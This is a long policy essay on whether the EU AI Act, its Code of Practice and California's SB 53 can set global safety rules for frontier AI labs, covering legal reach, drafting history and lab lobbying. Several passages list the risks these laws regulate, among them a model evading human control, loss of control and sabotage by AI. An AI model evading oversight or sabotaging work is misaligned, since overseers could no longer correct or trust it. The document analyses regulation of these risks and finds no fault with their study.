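# The AI safety case for using EU and California law to set global standards for frontier labs

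## The two laws and the argument built on their reach

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell access to the same models in many countries. Most of the leading labs are based in the United States, several of them in California. The European Union and California both have some power over these companies, and both have passed laws on the severe risks their models may pose. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties for providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

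Some AI safety researchers and organisations see such laws as a way to set safety rules for labs everywhere. Labs want to sell in large markets, so they will follow the rules there. Once a lab has built its practices around one strict set of rules, keeping laxer practices elsewhere may not be worth the trouble. On this view, someone who wants safer AI worldwide may achieve more by improving one law in Brussels or Sacramento than by lobbying dozens of governments. The argument relies on claims about what the laws cover and about how companies and other governments will respond, and the two need different evidence.

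### Whom each law binds

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A GPAI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or for free. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this rule. Its main effect was to give companies more time to meet the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

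The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads "placing on the market" broadly. Under its *General FAQ* on the guidelines it has issued, a lab does this when it offers a model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. Even internal use can count, if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

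A provider's duties depend largely on the scale of training, which the Act measures in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The European Commission's rough test for a GPAI model is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or video. Providers of such models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that its model above the threshold is an exception. As of May 2026, the Commission was reviewing the 10^25 figure. Releasing a model as open source removes some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

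The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Making a new model available to a third party is enough to "deploy" it, which triggers the duty to publish a report on it. None of these three definitions mentions California.

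Commentators have tended to read a geographic limit into the clause. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, say the report is due when a developer releases a model "in California", but the clause does not include those words. Lawyers at the firm Baker Botts are more careful in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). They note that the law is not explicitly limited to developers based in the state, and they expect California to apply it to companies that sell there, as it does with its other laws.

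### What the laws demand and what a breach costs

In 2025, the EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice (the Code), drafted with the help of AI safety researchers, that explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The table draws partly on a comparison by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, of the Code with SB 53 and similar state laws.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk level | SB 53 |
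|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers that place a GPAI model on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, with no territorial wording |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue | No threshold | Above $500 million for most duties |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
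| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | California's Attorney General |

The two laws impose overlapping duties but differ in how much they leave the lab to decide. Article 55 of the Act, on the *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds duties set by the law itself, including one to reduce the risks a provider finds. SB 53 requires a lab to write and follow its own safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law sets no standards or methods for the framework's contents. A lab that promises little therefore has little to breach. The Californian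 law is stronger on publicity. SB 53 requires the lab to publish the framework on its website, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Under the Code, the lab sends its framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

SB 53 also covers a narrower set of harms than the Code. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. According to METR, the Code lists similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

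The EU allows much larger fines than California. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies once a company's turnover passes €500 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers can be fined. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause in the full statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, does not mention them.

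Suppose a lab in Seoul has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, had revenue of $2 billion last year, and sells access online to customers in Paris and Los Angeles. The AI Act applies to the lab because it has customers in Paris. The lab must appoint a representative in the EU before launch, notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross 10^25 FLOP, and carry out the evaluations and risk assessments. The Commission could fine it up to $60 million. SB 53 also covers the lab, as a large frontier developer. The lab must publish a framework, release a report with the model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, one-sixtieth of the maximum EU fine.

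Small changes to the lab can change which duties apply. If it had trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the European duties would remain but SB 53 would not apply. If it had the larger model but revenue of only $300 million, it would owe California basic disclosures and incident reports, with no civil penalty for failing to provide them. If it kept its next model out of the EU, the Act would not bind it as that model's provider. If it stopped serving California, SB 53 as written would still apply, and a court might have to decide whether a state can regulate a lab that does not serve it.

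Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### Reach is not the same as spread

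A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to companies based outside the territory of the government that made it, as when a lab in Seoul has to evaluate its model under EU law because it has customers in Paris. If the lab then gives its customers in Brazil the same safeguards because running two versions would be inconvenient, that is a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU. If Brazil's legislature later writes EU-style duties into Brazilian law, the effect is de jure. Both kinds of spread can also start from California, in which case they are called a California effect.

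Discussions of AI policy often conflate a law's reach, compliance with it, and its de facto spread, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. When an American lab files documents with the AI Office, it is obeying a law that applies to it, which is evidence of reach and compliance. Only what the lab does for models or customers outside the EU's jurisdiction is evidence about de facto spread.

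The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, gave five conditions for it. The market has to be large enough that companies will not give it up. The government needs the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them. It also has to choose rules that are stricter than those elsewhere, at least on some points. The rules should apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than capital. Production also has to be hard to divide, so that making one version for every market costs less than making separate versions.

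Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI. They turned the mobility condition into a question about demand, asking whether buyers will keep buying a product if compliance makes it more expensive or worse. They treated divisibility as a matter of what it costs to keep separate versions. A company that has to change something early in development, which they call "early forking", may end up maintaining two technology stacks, while one that only has to change a label or a setting can easily keep two versions.

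For frontier models, the last condition holds for some rules but not others. A lab is unlikely to train one large model for Europe and another for everyone else, and it cannot protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by securing only the European copy. Rules about how a lab trains, tests or guards a model could therefore have worldwide benefits without a separate decision to extend them. But a lab can change the filters on a chatbot's answers by country, and it may release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, or not release it there at all.

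### The argument in five premises

Advocates have seldom spelled out every step. Put in order, the argument needs all of these:

1. The law applies to labs based elsewhere.
2. Those labs comply, and do not leave the market instead.
3. What they do to comply spreads beyond that market, through their own choices or through other governments' laws.
4. The rules reduce the risk of severe harm, and do not merely produce paperwork.
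5. Someone enforces the rules, so that compliance does not depend on goodwill.

The premises can fail separately. For example, if each of the five independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true about a third of the time. Partial success is still possible, since a well-enforced EU law would change how labs treat Europeans even if its standards didn't spread. But a pandemic that began with a model sold elsewhere would not stop at the EU's border, so for catastrophic risks the argument depends heavily on the premise about spread.

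### Who made the argument, and who doubted it

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal without specific rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. Their forecast was mostly about "high-risk" products (medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology), which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They discussed foundation models only briefly. They thought developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default, and that lawmakers might later add specific rules, which lawmakers did. They thought the United States was less likely than China to copy the EU.

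The pair had a practical reason for asking whether EU rules would spread. If they would, people worried about advanced AI had more reason to work on them, and the report calls getting them right "a matter of global importance". The value of that work also depends on whether outsiders can improve the rules and whether the same people could do more good elsewhere. They were about 75% confident that a stronger effect was desirable; a bad rule spreads by the same route as a good one. They were more confident that better EU rules would be worth having. They also saw a possible American version, in which a state such as California regulates first and large companies, already bearing the cost, lobby for a federal law that puts their competitors under the same burden.

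On AI safety forums, an early doubter who was already working on the EU rules wanted to hear the best case that the work was wasted. This person saw little evidence that EU decisions on digital technology mattered much abroad, except on data protection and perhaps machinery, and thought the Brussels effect might be partly a story that EU officials liked to tell. Severe rules could shrink the European market until labs no longer cared about it, and a technological split between China and the United States could stop any standard from becoming global. The doubter thought the most likely failure was that the rules would achieve nothing, like the cookie banners on European websites, while everyone felt that the problem was being dealt with. Another participant added that an ineffective law might spread easily, since other governments could copy it to look active.

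None of these doubts concerns legal reach. They are about whether labs stay, whether practices spread and whether the rules work.

In the discussion of California at that time, one participant thought the state's rules would carry special weight because so much advanced AI work happened there. Anderljung was sceptical because a company can easily move training out of a state regulator's reach by using a data centre in another state. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its duties apply to the company that does the training, wherever the computers are.

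In December 2023, just after EU negotiators had agreed on the Act, one assessment from within the same community rated the EU's leverage over frontier labs as moderate. The EU had about 17% of world GDP. According to the assessment, labs would probably accept sensible rules that did not cost too much, and would go to court or leave if the rules were bad or very expensive. Regulators could therefore impose only limited costs, enough to gain some safety but nowhere near enough to pause AI development on their own. The assessment found few signs that the US or UK was imitating the EU. It suggested that regulators elsewhere might instead defer to the AI Office's findings about a particular model, much as many countries' drug regulators defer to the American one.

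The most confident statement came in July 2025, when the EU published the Code. *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a newsletter issue from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that labs would sign because the Act is compulsory and following the Code is the surest way to satisfy it. It concluded that, with compliance so likely, a comparable American law "may no longer be a priority" for people working on AI safety.

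That conclusion requires more than compliance. The practices must also carry over to models and uses that EU law does not cover, and they must last even if European enforcement turns out to be weak or American politics turns against the EU. When the newsletter came out, the Commission was still more than a year away from being able to fine anyone under these rules. The conclusion depends heavily on the hedge "may." Supporters of SB 53 kept backing the bill anyway, and Newsom signed it less than three months after the newsletter came out.

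### Does the law reach foreign labs?

The first premise is mainly a question of legal text, but the others depend on what labs and governments have done. The sections below test those in turn.

The premise holds for the EU, within limits. The Act's safety duties explicitly bind every company that trains a model above the threshold and deploys it, or will deploy it, in the EU. The 2026 amendments kept this wording, and METR reads it the same way. The main gap is before launch, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that precede a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions. A lab planning a European launch still has to notify the Commission early, but a lab that keeps a model for its own research, or sells it only in other regions, may have no duties under the Act for that model. Theft of such a model, or loss of control over it, could be just as dangerous.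 SB 53 handles internal use better because it requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks.

California's reach is less certain because of the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. The American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, accepts that after this decision a law's practical effects outside the state are not enough by themselves to invalidate it. But it also points to a footnote in which the Court left open the possibility that such disputes might test the territorial limits of state power on other grounds. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States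 as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) treats a ban on extraterritorial state laws as a firm part of the Constitution. It concedes, however, that few accept the extreme version, which forbids any effect outside the state.

The pork ruling helps California most when a lab sells into the state, because California is then setting terms for its own market. It helps much less when a lab has no customers or offices there, which is when SB 53's lack of a territorial limit would matter.

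This dispute changes little for most of the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, and Singer and Phillips-Robins attribute the state's influence to that. They count California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. California's power over these companies is ordinary authority over local businesses and owes little to the size of its market. The question is open for a foreign lab whose only tie to the state is a model that Californians can download for free.

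## How safety researchers helped write the EU Code of Practice

Rules that bind foreign labs do little good if they are weak. The AI Act requires providers of the largest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter provides the detail. Nine outside experts led its drafting, and most had already worked on AI safety or the governance of advanced AI.

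### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission's AI Office picked 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three produced the safety chapter. Nearly 1,000 people from labs, other companies, civil society and universities attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

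The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, and the first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes separate workshops between the chairs and model providers, the first of them three weeks before the first draft. Companies' comments at these workshops were not attributed, though the Commission promised all participants high-level minutes.

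The European Parliament's research service noted that the Code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 (EPRS, 2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

### Who led the safety chapter

The title page of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists the nine. The backgrounds below come from the biographies the Commission published when the work began.

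| Working group | Name | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | AI for science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi | Standards for frontier AI, University of Oxford |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Helped build research and evaluation teams at the UK AI Safety Institute; earlier at DeepMind |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Pioneer of deep learning, Université de Montréal |
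| | Daniel Privitera | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Former Member of the European Parliament; technology policy at Stanford |
| | Markus Anderljung | AI regulation and compute governance; former deputy director of the research group GovAI |
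| | Anka Reuel | Technical AI governance, Stanford |

Bengio, Privitera, Zacherl and Rajkumar had the most direct record in AI safety. Bengio chaired the report whose writing Privitera led. Anderljung, Ziosi and Reuel worked on how to govern advanced AI, while Schaake came from technology policy more broadly. Samwald's biography is mostly about medicine and science, but Campos, in the August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, credits him with good work on model evaluations.

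Anderljung has the clearest connection to the argument about global standards, since he had co-written the 2022 study of the Brussels effect. His involvement is not evidence that the other eight shared his interest in the effect, or that he expected this text to spread beyond the EU.

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said that METR, the research organisation RAND and all Western frontier developers had joined the process, and that there had been more than ten workshops for the developers. He did not name any passage that came from METR or RAND. SaferAI had published its own risk-management framework for frontier AI, and Campos thought the Code largely improved on it. The two may share ideas, but this is weaker evidence of SaferAI's influence than a record of what it proposed and the chairs accepted.

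### What a lab has to do

A lab can follow the chapter or show in some other way that it meets the Act's safety duties. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during drafting, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, and CSET writes the same. However, the Code's objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website in *Code of Practice*, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

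A lab that signs first writes its safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it releases a new model, it goes through a cycle that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives in full:

1. The lab identifies the risks. It always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
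2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out the pathways to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. A rating such as "moderate" is enough. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker to draw out dangerous abilities. Independent evaluators also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe, or the lab has searched early and found nobody qualified.
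3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four standard risks, the framework sets measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The lab has to leave a safety margin for faulty tests and failing safeguards.
4. If a risk is too high, the lab holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also protect the model's weights against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.
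5. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim version. The report justifies the decision to proceed and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the lab normally updates the report every six months.

The security requirement does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. After release, the lab must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, within two days if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The lab must also divide responsibility for risk among its own people. One way to do this is to have a board committee oversee the risks and to assign the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products.

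Suppose a lab decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can break into a simulated company network in 40% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 34%, but the testers think a skilled attacker could raise that by ten percentage points. That would put the model above the threshold, so the lab has to add safeguards and reassess before release. Another lab could set its threshold at 70% and release the same model without the added safeguards. It would have to justify that threshold to the AI Office, but the Code does not specify one.

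Papadatos counts this discretion among the Code's main gaps. He contrasts it with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though he concedes that nobody can yet set such limits for every AI risk. CSET sees some protection in requiring labs to set their criteria in advance, which makes the criteria harder to relax when a release is near.

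That protection is limited, because a lab may update its framework as long as it records how and why. Campos illustrated the danger with a case from before the Code, when Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. He thought it did so partly because it was not ready to meet the standard. A signatory could not make that change, because the Code requires its security goal to cover insiders. The Code constrains labs much more where it sets a minimum like this than where it only requires a justification.

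### How much of it was new

Labs had already promised much of what the drafters wanted. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model release reports. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

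This suggests that most of the drafters' requirements were ones that at least some labs could meet. It does not show that labs were meeting them, because passages in company documents only state policy, and the study explicitly makes no judgement about legal compliance. With five companies out of more than a dozen, many others may also have promised nothing. The third draft had 16 safety commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), while the final chapter has ten, so the results for individual measures may not apply to the final text.

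CSET nevertheless judged the chapter far more demanding than current practice. The two findings can both be true if each lab had adopted some measures and skipped others, which is how Campos described the industry. Papadatos found no company framework that comprehensively covered all four standard risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. He thought the biggest advances were requiring labs to model how harm would occur and to estimate its probability, since they had mostly just compared test scores with capability thresholds.

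These favourable reviews are not fully independent of each other. Campos was one of Stelling's co-authors, and both commented on drafts of Papadatos's article. CSET had no stated part in drafting the Code, so its similar verdict on the chapter's rigour carries more weight.

### What Campos expected to change

Campos expected the Code to have visible effects by mid-2026. His rough guess was that labs would have to fulfil at least 75% of the commitments by then, though security against insiders would likely take longer. He expected labs to more consistently finish their tests before release, and to tell governments, if not the public, how large they thought the risks were. Company representatives had told him that the Code ranked much higher among their priorities than earlier voluntary pledges.

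He was more excited about the Code raising "the ceiling than the floor". He thought the least careful labs would do as little as they could get away with, and the EU alone would struggle to stop them. But the best labs still had plenty of room to improve, and the methods they developed for the Code would remain available to others even if enforcement was weak. This is only partly reassuring for catastrophic risks, since a disaster could start at the least careful lab.

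Campos also hoped that the Code would give safety research a faster route into labs, because several measures require the "state of the art". If researchers developed a better method and the AI Office noticed it, the Office might ask labs to use it within 8 to 12 months. But the Code does not settle who decides what counts as state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), including Ziosi and Papadatos, addresses this problem. In May 2026, The Future Society (2026), a think tank involved in the memo, still listed how to settle competing claims about the state of the art as a question that the Act and the Code leave open.

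Campos's main regret was whistleblower protection, which he called "one of the biggest failures". He said it had survived three drafts but disappeared from the last, probably under pressure from a large company, though he was not sure. The final text still lists not retaliating against staff who take concerns to the authorities as an example of a healthy risk culture, but this is weaker than a separate commitment. Campos wanted other jurisdictions, including the United States, to do more on whistleblowing and public transparency, both of which SB 53 later covered. His position is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's suggestion a month earlier that a comparable American law might no longer be a priority.

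### What the chairs asked for, and how far they thought it would travel

The nine drafters published a closing statement with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and thought it could be a starting point for global standards. They were judging their own work, and they did not predict that labs would apply the chapter outside Europe.

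Most of the statement is about what the Commission still had to do. The chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. They also asked for regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

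The chairs also worried about staffing and backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute had done, with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California to approach candidates. They asked for a unit to follow developments at the frontier, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and closer work with other governments. Without these steps, the AI Office might lack the people to find weak points in the labs' detailed reports.

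Papadatos argued more directly that the Code would probably have both a de facto and a de jure effect abroad. CSET also thought the Code could have a global impact, but noted that a lab could comply with the Act by its own methods, which would limit the Code's role as a global standard. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, suggested a third route through American courts, where a judge might treat failure to follow the Code as a lack of reasonable care if a model caused harm. They were confident that this would happen, but cited no case in which it had.

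### Too strict, or too kind to the labs?

Industry groups mostly said the Code demanded too much. After the third draft, twelve European digital associations still found the reporting duties too heavy (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar complaint about the final text, although its representative accepted that the safety measures had become more streamlined (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

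Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati replied that companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply. Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues is also evidence against the claim that the measures were unworkable, at least individually, but neither reply establishes the cost of carrying out all of them at once.

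Critics in civil society thought the labs had too much influence. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. After the Code was published, several members of the European Parliament objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on late changes. They said these changes had reduced public transparency and weakened risk assessment.

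The Commission's Henna Virkkunen defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", and the chairs wrote about difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They had also planned extra workshops for civil society after the third draft. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the process transparent and inclusive, and said other governments could learn from its successes and mistakes. These points are reasonable defences of the overall process, but they don't address the complaint about who saw the text in the final weeks.

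Rights groups also objected to what the drafters had removed. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, as Fortune (2025) reports. By the third draft, according to the open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material had become voluntary. The final text partly reverses this. When labs identify risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes both subjects, but neither is among the four risks they must always assess. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, welcomed the final provisions on fundamental rights but joined the protest over the late changes.

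Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had weakened its position by treating signatures from big companies as the measure of success. That meant every lab could threaten to withhold its signature while the experts were still writing the code. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text was published, that it would not sign.

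## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and what followed in the United States

The EU Code added detail to duties that a law already imposed, but California had no such law when drafting began. Governor Newsom had vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, the day before the Code's opening session.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. As first written, it required a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The bill passed the legislature easily, but technology groups said it would stifle innovation, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in federal office. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a bill aimed only at the most advanced models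 could give the public false confidence.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for recommendations. Their final report, in June 2025, called for "targeted interventions", and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to match it. The revised bill required labs to publish how they assess and limit the danger from their models and to do what they had published, but no longer to establish that a model was safe. SB 53 still covered only the most advanced models, which suggests that Newsom had cared more about how demanding the earlier bill's duties were than about its narrow scope.

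In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 53 had three: Encode, an AI advocacy group that began as a youth movement; the Secure AI Project, which works on policy for severe AI risks; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic policy. Two industry groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto this bill too. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz praised parts of it but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

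Legislators weakened the bill late in the process. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by nomadsvagabonds on OpenAI's lobbying, reports that on 29 August 2025 an Assembly committee removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million, which for a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion is 0.01% of revenue instead of 0.1%.

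### OpenAI's request to let the EU Code count

While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat labs as compliant with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code. Under his proposal, labs could also comply through a safety agreement with a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for risks to national security.

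An American lab was asking California to accept a European standard, which looks like strong evidence for the Brussels effect. Companies that already comply with one set of rules have a reason to want the same rules elsewhere, and Lehane complained of "duplication and inconsistencies".

However, he asked California to accept a lab's signature on the Code without proof that the lab was following it. If a lab signed and then broke its promises, California would have had to rely on Brussels to act. A lab could also have avoided the Code by making a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI. Nomadsvagabonds called this "substitution". On these terms, the EU Code would have reduced California's requirements without making anyone follow European rules.

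Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would gain from rules that slowed their American rivals. He offered no evidence, and OpenAI stood to benefit from the argument. But if he was right, California has little practical power over Chinese labs, even though SB 53 has no territorial limit.

California did not adopt the proposal. The final law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, but it has no such provision for the EU Code. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed its "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government."

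### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, ten days after the committee's cuts. Anthropic (2025) said that the federal government was the best place to regulate frontier AI safety, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53's disclosure duties to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was about competition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies or something similar, but as models became more powerful, a lab might be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with its rivals. If every large lab had to disclose, none could gain an advantage by stopping. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require more detail about tests and safeguards and to let regulators update the rules, and it warned that the computing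 threshold might miss some powerful models.

The statement does not claim that California's market would force foreign labs to comply, or that labs would apply Californian rules abroad. The closest it comes is a closing promise to work with policymakers "in Washington and around the world". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, so any of them could support SB 53 as regulation for itself and its neighbours without expecting the rules to spread further.

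Others did argue that California could influence rules elsewhere. Nomadsvagabonds pointed to the state's past influence on emissions and privacy rules, and hoped its AI law would push the federal government towards a strong national standard. Lehane asked California to accept other governments' frameworks, but wrote in the same letter that the state is most effective when it "sets the path for other states and countries".

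### Did the endorsement serve Anthropic's interests?

McCune thought SB 53 risked "squeezing out startups" and "entrenching the biggest players". On this view, Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. The company already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would mostly burden competitors that did not. Endorsing it would also make Anthropic look responsible to customers and officials.

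The reply to the moat argument is that the law spares small companies most of its duties and all of its civil penalties. Competitors that face the full law include Google and Meta, which can afford compliance far more easily than Anthropic can. The law also limits Anthropic's freedom to back out of its promises. The moat argument becomes stronger if later laws add expensive duties or cover smaller firms. It also applies to labs other than Anthropic. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the AI executive Darren Kimura's view that the stricter rules OpenAI requested in 2026 could protect established companies and still be necessary.

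Anthropic's motive matters less than what its support could achieve. If labs endorse only what they already do, their endorsements will help pass modest laws but do little for stricter ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found roughly this pattern in the states, where the most demanding bills had failed and "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law.

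In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. SB 53 requires a lab to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and Anthropic said the law would stop labs from quietly abandoning voluntary commitments. But Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and a promise that appears only there may still be easy to drop.

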